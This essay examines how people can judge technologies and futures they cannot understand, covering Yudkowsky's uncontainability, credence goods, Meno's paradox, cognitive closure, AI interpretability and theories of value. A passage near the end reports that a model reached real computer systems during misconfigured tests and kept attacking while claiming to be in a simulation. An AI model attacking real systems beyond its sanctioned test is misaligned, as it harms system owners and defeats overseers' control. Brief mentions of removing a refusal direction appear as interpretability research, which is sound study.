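# Judging outcomes and technologies that humans cannot fully understand or describe

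## What it means to judge an outcome one cannot describe

People sometimes have to decide whether a technology, a policy or a future would be good even though they cannot explain how it works, list what it might lead to, or say in advance what would make it good. Patients agree to operations they could not describe, and governments fund research hoping for discoveries nobody can yet name. Philosophers have argued about the problem since Plato. Economists study a version of it in the markets for repairs and medical care, and writers on artificial intelligence discuss it because a machine more capable than its makers might propose plans they cannot assess.

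Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses the air conditioner as an example. Someone from the tenth century, asked how people a thousand years later might cool a house, could suggest building in the hills or bringing in water from a stream. However clever she was, she would not suggest an air conditioner, because she doesn't know that compressing a gas heats it, that letting it expand cools it, or that an electric current can drive the compressor. Even if she drew the exact blueprint by accident, she would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything. Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* relative to an observer when its best plans rest on facts the observer doesn't know, so that the observer would not expect them to work even after seeing them. An agent can have this advantage in one field and lack it in another. For example, nobody has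 it at noughts and crosses, because any adult can learn to play the game perfectly.

*Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, moves the example to the eleventh century. The observer now sees only a sketch of the machine and never sees it run. This condition matters a great deal because if the machine were switched on, she would soon feel the room grow cool, even if she knew nothing about gases.

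The example separates abilities that usually go together. *Understanding* is the ability to explain how a thing works and predict what it does when conditions change. It normally depends on a *model*, a representation in the head or on paper from which one can work out the thing's consequences. *Prediction* is narrower, since one can say what will happen without being able to say why. *Evaluation* means judging how good or bad an outcome is, before or after it occurs. *Recognition* means telling that an outcome is good when one encounters it, without having been able to describe it beforehand.

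The air conditioner is an easy case of recognition because the observer could always have said she wanted a cool house, though the means of cooling it were beyond her. A listener who had heard only unaccompanied chant would be in a harder position. He could not have asked for a string quartet, though he might love one at first hearing.

Even when people can feel what a machine does, they can misjudge how good it is. Many portable air conditioners have a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window. Outdoor air then leaks in through gaps in the building to replace it and warms the other rooms. Someone sitting in front of the machine feels a cool breeze and may never notice this, so she can't tell whether she bought a good machine just from feeling cooler.

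### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People can also predict an outcome without understanding how it will come about. Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human player. A spectator would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to foresee its moves, but anyone can foresee that it will beat an amateur. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives this example on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The rules of chess are public and the result follows strictly from the moves, but according to the website, no mind can survey all the games the rules permit. A surprising move by a stronger player is therefore evidence about positions the spectator has not worked out, and she should revise her view of who is ahead even if she cannot see what the move is for.

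A program's ability to surprise people is not enough reason to trust it. Arbital notes that a program may be hard to predict simply because it searches parts of a problem that people find difficult to handle, even if it performs worse than they do. Confidence in Stockfish depends on its long record of games and on everyone agreeing that checkmate decides who won.

In a variant called losing chess, players try to get rid of all their pieces. A spectator who does not know whether a strong engine is playing chess or losing chess can be confident that it will achieve its goal, but she has no idea who will have pieces left at the end. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same limited kind of forecast about AI, that the smarter the system is, the surer one can be that it will reach whatever outcome it was steering toward.

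Whether that is a good place to arrive is a separate matter, and competence can make things worse. Suppose that a system reaches its goal with probability *p*. Its goal is worth +*v* to us with probability *q* and −*v* otherwise, and a failure is worth nothing either way. The expected value of letting it act is then

*p* × [*qv* − (1 − *q*)*v*] = *pv*(2*q* − 1).

Raising *p* helps if *q* is above one half and does harm if *q* is below it. So a spectator who is unsure of the system's goal needs some evidence about *q* before she can count skill in the system's favour, and watching the system succeed at tasks does not by itself provide that evidence.

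Disagreement about goals is a different problem, because better forecasts will not resolve it. Two neighbours may agree on every fact about a proposed motorway, including how many minutes it would save and which houses it would remove, and still disagree about whether to build it.

### Four obstacles to judging in advance

At least four things can stop a person from seeing beforehand that something is good. Distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies.

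An outcome may be hard to judge only because the relevant facts are hidden. Somebody buying a used car knows what a worn gearbox is and why she does not want one, but she cannot see whether this car has one. An inspection would tell her, but inspections cost money and the seller may not allow one.

The mechanism may instead be unknown. People can bake good bread for years without knowing what yeast is. They can judge the loaf well enough and predict how it will turn out in their own kitchen, but they cannot say what will happen when something changes, such as the flour or the altitude. Repeated trials help, but only across the conditions that somebody has tried.

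A missing concept is harder to notice for the person who lacks it. A newcomer to football watches a striker score and the referee disallow the goal. She saw where every player stood but cannot tell what was wrong, because she has no concept of offside. Until someone mentions the rule, she is in *unawareness*, which means she has not thought of the possibility at all, as opposed to having thought of it and found it unlikely. A friend can explain the rule in a minute, since offside is built from concepts she already has, like "defender" and "pass". Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox* observes that much everyday learning is like this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom the magazine quotes, argued in 1980 that we have no idea how learning could take anyone from a poorer system of concepts to a richer one. He concluded that the richer structures must be innate and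 that experience merely triggers them. Some philosophers go further and hold that certain truths are out of reach for human minds however much time and evidence they have, a limit they call *cognitive closure*.

Finally, the judge's own wants may change. Suppose a man who loves the city is deciding whether to move to a village. He can visit, study the bus timetable and talk to the residents. But after two years there he may no longer care about theatres and will truthfully say that the move was good, though if he had stayed he might have said just as truthfully that staying was good. He cannot settle which of these judgments to rely on by gathering more information. The extreme form of this problem is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a *transformative experience*, which may change what a person wants and whose character they cannot know in advance.

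The tenth-century observer lacks facts, an understanding of the mechanism and several concepts, but her wants don't change. She wants a cool house both before and afterwards, so her position is much easier than that of someone asked to approve a future in which people would value different things.

### What a buyer can tell, and when

Economists sometimes classify goods by when buyers can judge them, which bears directly on recognition. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated a distinction he had drawn in 1970 between search and experience qualities. Buyers can determine *search qualities*, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they pay. They discover *experience qualities*, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods* in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* explains that buyers of these goods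 may observe the benefit they get and still be unable to judge whether they received the type or quality they needed.

One object can have all three kinds of quality. An air conditioner's colour is a search quality, its cool breeze is an experience quality, and whether it wastes electricity is, for most owners, a credence quality.

In Nelson's account, when a buyer can judge a product's qualities only by using it ("experience qualities"), her main protection is that she need not buy it again. Her best strategy is to try a certain number of brands and stay with the best. This works for tuna because a bad tin costs little and she can try another brand. It does not help someone who chooses only once, such as a society that adopts a technology it cannot later give up.

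Credence goods are harder to judge, because the buyer learns so little from using them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the mechanic replaces the entire engine, the owner notices no difference. She can see whether the fault is gone, but if it is, she cannot tell whether she got the right repair or far more than she needed. She may not even know whether the mechanic replaced anything. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) adds that a patient whose appendix was removed needlessly does just as well as one who needed the operation. Bad results can mislead too. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed anything. The absence of a fault or of pain is a *proxy*, something measurable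 that people use in place of the outcome they care about.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field evidence on how often sellers recommend or provide services that customers don't need. In a Swiss experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them (27.8%) recommended some. More than half of the repairs made during undercover visits to garages were unnecessary, and in a study of taxis about 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour. These sellers had a motive to mislead, so the figures don't show how often people err when nobody is exploiting them. The dental figure may also include honest mistakes, though the review counts every such recommendation as fraudulent. The researchers could tell that the recommendations were unnecessary because they had established beforehand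 that the patient's teeth were sound, which an ordinary patient cannot do.

Doctors can come closer to judging for themselves whether they need a treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The groups may differ in other ways, including health, but the result is consistent with the idea that better-informed patients refuse some operations that others accept.

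The customer does not always need the knowledge herself. A warranty makes the mechanic pay if the fault returns, and she can see whether it does. She can also ask for the old part to check that he replaced it. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices alone give experts a reason to be honest if customers resemble one another, if they stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, and if they can either verify the type of repair or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. These conditions are demanding, and they also require that someone knows what the right repair would have been.

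### Meno's paradox

An older and more general doubt is whether anyone can recognise what they could not describe. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates and Meno have failed to say what virtue is, and Socrates suggests that they look for it together. Meno asks how Socrates will search for something when he does not know at all what it is, what he will propose as the thing to look for, and how he will know, if he finds it, that it is the thing he did not know. Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma, in which a person has no need to search for what he already knows and cannot search for what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

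The usual reply is that a partial description can be enough to recognise something. Someone who has lost her keys knows what they look like, so she can recognise them without knowing where they are. The philosophers Gail Fine and Terence Irwin read Meno's challenge in a similar way. On their view, it applies only to someone whose mind is blank about the object, and a few true beliefs would be enough to escape it.

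Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, thinks this is too easy on Socrates. Both speakers have some ideas about virtue, but Socrates' own rules prevent them from using those ideas. Earlier in the dialogue, he counts anyone who cannot define virtue as "not knowing at all" what it is, and he wants a definition that identifies the single thing that makes all the virtues virtues. He also holds that one must know what a thing is before one can know what it is like or know its parts. Together, these rules exclude every clue that might have helped. A parent trying to soothe a crying baby can try one thing after another because she knows what a calm baby is like. Ebrey's contrasting case is a search for "my nephew's favourite thing to play with", in which someone who had only that description could hold the thing without recognising it.

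We can reject Socrates' rules, since it seems possible to recognize a brave act without being able to define courage. But the nephew's toy is a problem even under looser standards, because the description is accurate and still gives the searcher nothing to look for in the object. She would have to watch the nephew. A partial description is enough when it includes some sign that the searcher can check, and an accurate description may not include one. "A good future" may well lack such a sign, like the description of the toy and unlike that of the keys.

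The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi drew a different lesson from the paradox. As Simpson (2026) recounts in *Tacit Knowing in Plato's Meno*, Polanyi argued that if all knowledge were explicit, we could not know a problem or look for its solution, yet scientists plainly do both. He concluded that we also have tacit knowledge, which we cannot put into words. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox can be resolved without tacit knowledge. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed, and traced the mistake to the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. The premise is false in chess, for example, where any beginner can check whether a king is in checkmate, but even a grandmaster may fail to find the moves that force it. The rule for checkmate is a *specification*, an exact statement of requirements that a result can be checked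 against.

Bradie and Simon seem right about problems that come with a test of this kind. Polanyi's idea keeps some appeal where a person can apply a test but cannot write it down, as when a listener hears his first quartet and knows that he likes it. But nobody can check an unwritten test for errors before relying on it. One can only compare its results with something else, if anything else is available. The owner of the quiet car is also sure that she recognises a good repair, and her confidence may feel exactly like that of the woman in the cool room. The evidence therefore needs to show under which conditions recognition is reliable.

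## Arguments about whether some things lie beyond human understanding

The observer who could not make sense of an air conditioner lacked several concepts that a teacher could have taught her. Believers in cognitive closure think that people today also lack concepts that no teacher could teach them. If they are right, anyone who waits for a full explanation before judging certain technologies or futures will never judge them. Their opponents think that humans can reach every explanation, given enough time and the right tools.

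### The case for limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that there may be truths no human can conceive of. Some people cannot acquire concepts that others have. Someone blind from birth does not know what red looks like, and an adult whose mind never develops beyond that of a nine-year-old cannot learn general relativity. If everyone had such a mind, general relativity would still be true, though nobody could grasp it. Nagel then imagined beings who understand things we cannot, just as we understand things that people with a nine-year-old's mind cannot. Even if no such beings exist, he reasoned, the facts they would have understood are still facts.

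The last step relies on realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of what anyone can think about it. The argument is strong for a realist, but it shows only that some things could lie beyond human understanding and cannot provide an example. Nagel's two cases also differ in what each person can predict, which matters for judging outcomes. A blind physicist can know the wavelength of red light and predict what drivers will do at a traffic signal, so she lacks the experience of seeing red. The nine-year-old lacks the theory and all the predictions that come with it.

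The linguist Noam Chomsky gives a biological reason to expect limits on human understanding. He divides open questions into *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, and *mysteries*, which they cannot. Children learn a language quickly from scattered examples, and Chomsky explains this by an inborn structure that lets them consider only certain kinds of grammar. The same structure would stop them from learning a language with a very different grammar. He thinks our ability to form scientific theories is similar, so whatever makes us good at physics may make us hopeless at something else. He compares us to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork.

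The comparison with rats is weaker than it looks, because people do not solve a prime-number maze by instinct either. They can solve it because somebody worked out what a prime number is and taught others, and rats have no comparable way of passing on knowledge. An inborn limit on what a mind can do unaided therefore need not limit what it can learn.

Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), proposed an actual mystery, which is how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a type of mind *M* *cognitively closed* with respect to a property *P* if and only if the procedures by which *M* forms concepts cannot extend to a grasp of *P*. Closure is usually relative to a kind of mind. Armadillos cannot solve problems in arithmetic that we find easy, and electrons are perfectly real although monkeys cannot think about them. McGinn's argument then goes roughly like this:

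1. Some natural property *P* of the brain explains consciousness.
2. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with their link to the brain, so it will not reveal *P*.
3. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property would make the link intelligible, so we cannot perceive *P*.
4. We introduce theoretical concepts to explain what we perceive. Physical explanations are enough for physical data, so inference from observations of the brain never leads to *P*.
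5. Human minds are therefore closed to *P*.

McGinn also argues that a general theory of how brains produce experiences would have to cover what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echo. To understand the theory, we would need a concept of that experience, and he thinks nobody can form one without having experiences of that kind.

Fodor's *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, describes the position as the view that we are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". McGinn's own explanation is closer to the second. He says descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be just as stuck if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

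Step 4 seems to be the weakest. At most it shows that studying the brain alone will not lead to *P*, but researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing while recording from their brains, so that experiences are among the data a theory must explain. McGinn also allows that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection. He imagines a mind that could solve the problem, but thinks it would have to form all its concepts that way, including its concept of the brain, and would be very unlike ours. It isn't obvious that a mind must form all its concepts that way to make any progress.

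McGinn concedes that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he claims that closure is everywhere but admits that the explanations suggested for it are not very impressive.

### Replies

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding": having an accurate theory of a thing, and finding that a theory makes intuitive sense. They call it *representational closure* when people could never produce the true theory, and *psychological closure* when they could never grasp it intuitively. People once found it obvious that the sun goes round the earth, and they were wrong. Physicists calculate accurately with quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once, although it may never make intuitive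 sense to anyone.

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn relies throughout on bewilderment, which is at best evidence of psychological closure. This criticism is fair to step 3, where he asks readers to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail. It is less fair to step 4, which concerns where concepts come from. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have not shown that the human mind can understand everything, but they are right that bafflement is poor evidence of a limit. If a physicist can use superposition to explain and predict how particles behave, she understands it, however strange she finds it.

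The American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so electrons do not puzzle it. We can ask how brains produce consciousness, and Dennett thought that we can work on questions we can state. In a 1991 review that Vlerick and Boudry quote, he also complained that McGinn had set limits on what we can understand without taking "a peek" at the concepts newer research had made available.

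The history of geometry gives Dennett some support. Greek mathematicians wanted to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method exists, which settled the question even though they had hoped to find one.

McGinn's paper contains a reply to this. He describes a *Humean mind*, after the philosopher David Hume, whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could watch water freeze and ask why, but it could never answer the question because it could not think of a molecule. Hume was wrong to think that human minds are like this, but we may be unable to answer some other question for a similar reason. Even if Dennett is right about every question we can state, his reply doesn't cover questions that nobody can state.

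In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the British physicist David Deutsch made the more sweeping claim that humans are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that any other being can. Part of his case rests on the universality of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with enough paper. A cleverer being's thinking is a physical process that a universal computer could simulate, so the being is ahead of us only in speed and memory, and machines can make up for both. Deutsch thinks that believing in any further gap amounts to appealing to the supernatural.

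Even if every thought is a computation, a person could carry out the steps without understanding what they are about. Suppose a clerk works through a cleverer being's thoughts on paper, at one step a second. A trillion steps would take her about 31,700 years. At the end she might have a page of symbols and no idea what they meant, like the man in John Searle's 1980 thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If anyone understands the answer, it is the being whose thoughts she simulated, and she can only take it on trust.

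Deutsch thinks understanding takes more than following steps. In his view, people come to understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and nothing limits the explanations they can reach this way. The universality of computation doesn't establish that there is no such limit. The success of science is some evidence for it, but those successes are by definition cases in which people found an explanation. The charge of supernaturalism also fails against McGinn. He thinks the missing theory is as natural as our account of how the liver produces bile, and something natural can still be beyond a creature's understanding, as a prime-number maze is for a rat.

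### Tools and other people

Boudry (2017), in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, reports that believers in permanent mysteries consider it hubris to think that humans have no such limits when a dog will never understand prime numbers. But people, unlike dogs, don't have to rely only on the brains they were born with. Boudry (2023) and his co-authors distinguish bare brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have the help of tools and other people. Since we can combine these aids in endless ways, Boudry and his co-authors conclude that anyone who calls something a mystery should have to show that no combination would bring us closer to a solution. Boudry and Vlerick add that scientists can also extend what they grasp intuitively, and see no good reason to suspect that human comprehension has an outer limit.

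This standard is too high for one side to meet, because nobody can survey every possible combination of tools, whether or not there are mysteries. An endless supply of combinations also need not reach everything, just as the endless series of even numbers doesn't include three. Boudry and his co-authors do establish that facts about unaided brains are not enough to prove closure.

A tool can extend a person's understanding or substitute for it. A sailor with a tide table knows when the harbour will be deep enough for her boat. If engineers build a barrage across the estuary, the table will be wrong and she won't know how to correct it. An oceanographer using the same table knows where the figures came from and can work out roughly how the barrage will change them.

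It is harder to say whether a group understands something. No single engineer can explain every part of a large passenger aircraft, but if the wing specialist can answer the engine specialist's questions, the engineers together can explain the aircraft and predict how it will behave in new conditions. It seems reasonable to say that the group understands it. A minister who has to license the aircraft does not share that understanding just because she can telephone the engineers. She has to decide whom to believe, as a car owner does with a mechanic.

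### Language and mathematics as limits

The tools we think with might limit what we can understand. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert calls language perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" humanity has developed, but also "horribly limited".

Wolpert argues that because brains use a lot of energy, we should expect natural selection to give an animal about as much intelligence as it needs to survive. We have no reason to think that is enough to understand the universe. Language and writing have taken us much further, but everything we write, including all our mathematics, is a finite string of symbols from a limited set. Wolpert wonders whether we marvel at how well such strings describe the physical world only because we cannot conceive of any part of reality that they fail to describe. A paramecium,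 a single-celled organism, has no idea what a question is, and we may lack something equally basic.

This seems difficult to test, since people would have to write the evidence down in symbols too. But Wolpert does weaken the argument from the success of science. The astronomer Arthur Eddington told of a man who fished with a two-inch net and concluded that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. If our mathematics is limited in a similar way, its success in describing some things is little evidence about whether there are others it can't describe.

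However, a finite string can describe some infinite things. The digits of π never end, but a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants. Most real numbers have no finite description in any given language, because there are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. But it is hard to name a practical question that has gone unanswered because one of these numbers can't be described.

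The Santa Fe Institute, introducing a version of the essay for the magazine *Aeon*, says that Wolpert ends with a possible way past the limits of human understanding, through contact with alien intelligence or a "hyper-computer" that could investigate what its makers cannot comprehend. Unless the machine could also teach us, we would be like the clerk, with results we did not understand.

### Concepts inside AI models

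*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar counting argument to large language models, the AI systems that produce text. Researchers who study the insides of these models usually look for concepts that people already have, such as refusing a request. The paper asks whether the models also use stable distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which it calls *xeno-representations*. If *M* is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are the rest of *M*, written *M* \ *H*.

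They treat a property of the model as the set of possible internal states in which it holds. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. A real computer has a finite number of states, *N*, and so 2<sup>*N*</sup> properties. Any of them can be described in *N* binary digits by writing 1 or 0 for each state. But there are too few shorter strings to describe most properties more briefly, and fewer than one property in a thousand can have a binary description that saves more than ten digits. For a system of only a hundred on–off switches, *N* is already about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

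The mathematics is correct, but it is very weak evidence about what models have learned. It applies equally to a box of a hundred light switches, which has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary, and that only experiments can establish whether trained models use any that people cannot interpret. The counting argument does not rule out the possibility that *M* \ *H* is empty.

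Pierucci and colleagues ran no such experiments. They propose that researchers look for internal structures that they can locate repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that nobody can describe consistently in human terms. In one hypothetical example, researchers gradually move a model's internal state from its representation of love towards that of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and the output changes in a regular way that fits no human concept. These representations are lists of numbers, so a midpoint between them always exists, and as Pierucci and colleagues say, it matters only if the model uses it consistently. Another hypothetical structure, the "echoid", makes distant pieces of text more likely to share a feature of spelling. They grant that people could describe this completely, so it is hard to see why it counts as a xeno-representation.

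The measurements they cite come from other researchers, and many concern familiar concepts. Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Removing it made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. Engels and colleagues found that models represent weekdays and months as circles and use the circles in calculations. The closest example to an alien concept comes from Kottur and colleagues, whose AI agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly for their task but that people found hard to interpret. However, a code can be hard to interpret even when it expresses only ideas that people can understand.

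Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers keep finding human concepts because their methods start from human labels. This is a fair point, so the lack of known xeno-representations is only weak evidence that they don't exist, though it isn't evidence that they do.

Pierucci and colleagues also discuss an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into incidents in which its models reached real computer systems during badly configured tests. The written reasoning of one model, Claude Mythos 5, contained repeated claims that it was working in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was on the real internet. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not reliably stop the model from attacking. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. It does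 suggest that an explanation in entirely familiar words can omit the cause of an action.

Suppose researchers found a structure that passed all the proposed tests. If they tried and failed to translate it, they could not tell from that failure whether no human could ever conceive of it or whether it only needed explaining, like offside in football.

### Effects and deadlines

People who cannot explain a thing may still be able to observe its effects, so much of this dispute matters less for evaluation than one might expect. Even if McGinn is right that we will never know how brains produce consciousness, we know that they do, and that a blow to the head can interrupt it. A Humean mind could learn which berries made it ill. Similarly, in the experiments that Pierucci and colleagues propose, researchers can alter a structure and measure what follows without knowing what the structure represents.

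But people can measure an effect only if they think to look for it. A researcher who counts refusals may miss a change in something else. Like bakers who know nothing of yeast, she also cannot tell under which new conditions a good record would no longer predict good results. The effect itself may sometimes be inconceivable. If McGinn is right about bats, and a drug gave its users a new kind of experience, nobody else could conceive of that experience, although the users' friends could still see whether they slept well and kept their jobs.

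People also have to make decisions by a certain date. Vlerick and Boudry call something cognitively closed only if humans could never know it even in principle, and they deliberately exclude whatever stays unknown for lack of time or resources. Deutsch's argument, if it works, shows that people would find an explanation in a finite time, but it sets no upper limit on that time. People can base a decision on an explanation only if they find it before they have to decide. If a parliament must vote in March on a technology that scientists will explain in sixty years, the explanation is no more use for that vote than one that humans could never understand.

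*At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay on the limits of physics, points out that people may have to solve a problem to preserve the conditions in which anyone can work on problems. If they take too long, a question they could have answered may go unanswered forever.

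## Whether something can be good for people who cannot conceive of it

The tenth-century observer could not have conceived of an air conditioner, but she knew that she wanted a cool house. In other cases, people cannot conceive of the benefit itself. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) gives the example of a child who cannot understand romantic love or why adults make such a fuss about it. He suggests that we may all be like children compared with beings whose brains allow emotions no human has felt.

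The child lives among adults who have been in love and can tell her something about it, but nobody can do that for an experience no human has had. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a thing is good for someone, and most of them rely on a judge who knows the thing well. Philosophers disagree about who the judge should be and whether the judge can be hypothetical.

### Mill's competent judges

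In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that actual people who have experienced two pleasures should judge between them. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A contented pig's opinion of philosophy does not count, because the pig has experienced only its own kind of pleasure. Mill also thought that people who give up poetry for idleness have often lost the ability to enjoy poetry, so a competent judge must still be able to enjoy both.

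Bostrom uses what he calls a "Millian best-judge argument" to defend much longer lives. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He thinks a 90-year-old can similarly judge better than a 20-year-old whether a 91st year is worth having. In a study he cites of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom admits that people close to death might be worse judges if they fear it irrationally.

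He also believes, from his own observation, that gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as people with little talent. If every gain in ability up to the human maximum is worth having, he argues, it would be odd if the next gain were worthless. But he notes that some musicians may have become good because they were unusually eager to begin with, in which case their eagerness doesn't come from knowing more about music. Even the best musicians can only judge abilities they have or nearly have, so their eagerness to improve is not evidence that far greater abilities would be worth having.

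Mill's test gives no result when no human has had one of the two pleasures, because there are no competent judges. The unknown pleasure might still be the better one if the judges' preference is only evidence of which is better. But if their preference is what *makes* a pleasure better, there is no fact yet about which is better. Later philosophers asked roughly what competent judges would say if there were any.

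### What a fully informed person would want

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed what philosophers now call a *full-information account*. On his view, a thing is good for a person if a fully and vividly informed version of her, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want her actual self to want it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

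Railton asks what the informed person would want for her *actual* self because her informed and actual selves can have different needs. An informed Lonnie who spoke the local language perfectly would not need a phrasebook, but he might want the actual Lonnie to buy one.

The informed person doesn't have to exist, so Railton can say that something is good for people who have never thought of it. Yudkowsky relies on a similar idea in *coherent extrapolated volition*, his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. But Lonnie's case is easy because he lacks only a few facts about digestion. To compare whole lives, the informed person would also have to know what each life is like to live.

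David Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no single point of view from which anyone could know what each possible life is like, because some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, a monk who has never left his valley does not know what other lives are like. Someone who remembers twenty years as an actor in Paris can live in the same cell and say the same prayers, but she cannot find out what the monastery is like for him.

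She might try one life after the other, but then the order would matter, since a dry tent is comfortable after a week in the rain but a hardship after a week in a palace. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help, because we have no reason to trust the verdict of someone who has just remembered several lifetimes at once. He also thought she might see her actual life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

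Connie Rosati added in 1995 that the informed person may be a stranger to the actual one, because experience changes character as well as knowledge. A timid man who had lived through a hundred battles might no longer be timid, and might despise the quiet life that the actual man loves. Rosati asked why the actual man should accept this person's advice about what is good for him. Sharing a name and a childhood does not seem to be enough of a reason.

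Despite these objections, the account may still be right about Lonnie, who remains much the same man after he learns about milk. The objections matter most when people can get the information only through an experience that changes them, as with goods that nobody can now conceive of.

### Lewis's theory and Bostrom's use of it

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a related theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He said that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

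A disposition can exist even if nothing ever triggers it. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. In the same way, a person can be disposed to value a piece of music that she never hears.

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, applied this theory to *posthumans*, his term for beings with much greater capacities than people today. In his paraphrase of Lewis, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and had thought about them as clearly as you could. If that is right, something may be a value for you now even though you don't want it or even want to want it, because you may lack the senses to become acquainted with it or the ability to think about it clearly enough. Bostrom concludes that people who explore posthuman ways of living need not give up their present values, because posthuman values may already be among them.

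The argument depends on what counts as a present disposition. A copper coin is not magnetic just because it would stick to a magnet if someone replaced the copper with iron. Similarly, if surgeons had to rebuild much of a woman's brain before she could have some experience, her love of it afterwards might come from the new brain, in which case it would not be evidence of what she is disposed to value today.

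Some changes seem to reveal a disposition that was already there. A man who has had cataracts since childhood may be delighted by colours after an operation, and we would naturally say that he was always capable of this delight. A drug that made him adore whatever he saw next would seem to create a new disposition instead. Bostrom's argument is convincing to the extent that posthuman goods are like the colours, but he doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds of change apart. Lewis's phrase "fullest possible" doesn't help, since it could mean the fullest acquaintance possible for a human imagination, which would exclude many of the goods that interest Bostrom.

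### Possible goods, real goods and reasons to seek them

Even if Lewis is right, his theory shows only that goods we cannot conceive of are possible, not that any exist or that we should look for them. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom is careful to say only that some posthuman values "may well" be of this kind. In the 2008 paper, he points out that posthuman life might not be valuable even if everybody judged it desirable, because nobody today is perfectly rational, informed or acquainted with it. He describes his case as defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn it.

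Bostrom argues that such goods plausibly exist because the range of lives open to posthumans is much larger than the range open to people with human capacities. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. The sage says it would be reasonable to suppose that so much land contains resources of enormous value.

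This argument seems right, but it doesn't show which changes would lead to better lives. If the larger range of possible lives includes every human life, the best life in it must be at least as good as the best human life, and with so many more possibilities it would be surprising if none were better. By the same reasoning, the worst life in it must be at least as bad as the worst human life, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

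A better life might also fail to benefit the person who seeks it. Bostrom imagines that Joe Bloggs, judging by his own standards, thinks the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. If Bloggs had to lose his memories, goals and personality to become Haydn, he might no longer exist to benefit. Bostrom replies that people could become posthuman gradually, keeping their memories and friends and choosing each step. He adds that growing up transforms an infant at least as much, and nobody thinks this is bad for the infant. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, since an infant has no marriage or life's work to abandon. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for Mr Bloggs overall if his deepest commitment is to Mrs Bloggs and she strongly wants him to stay as he is.

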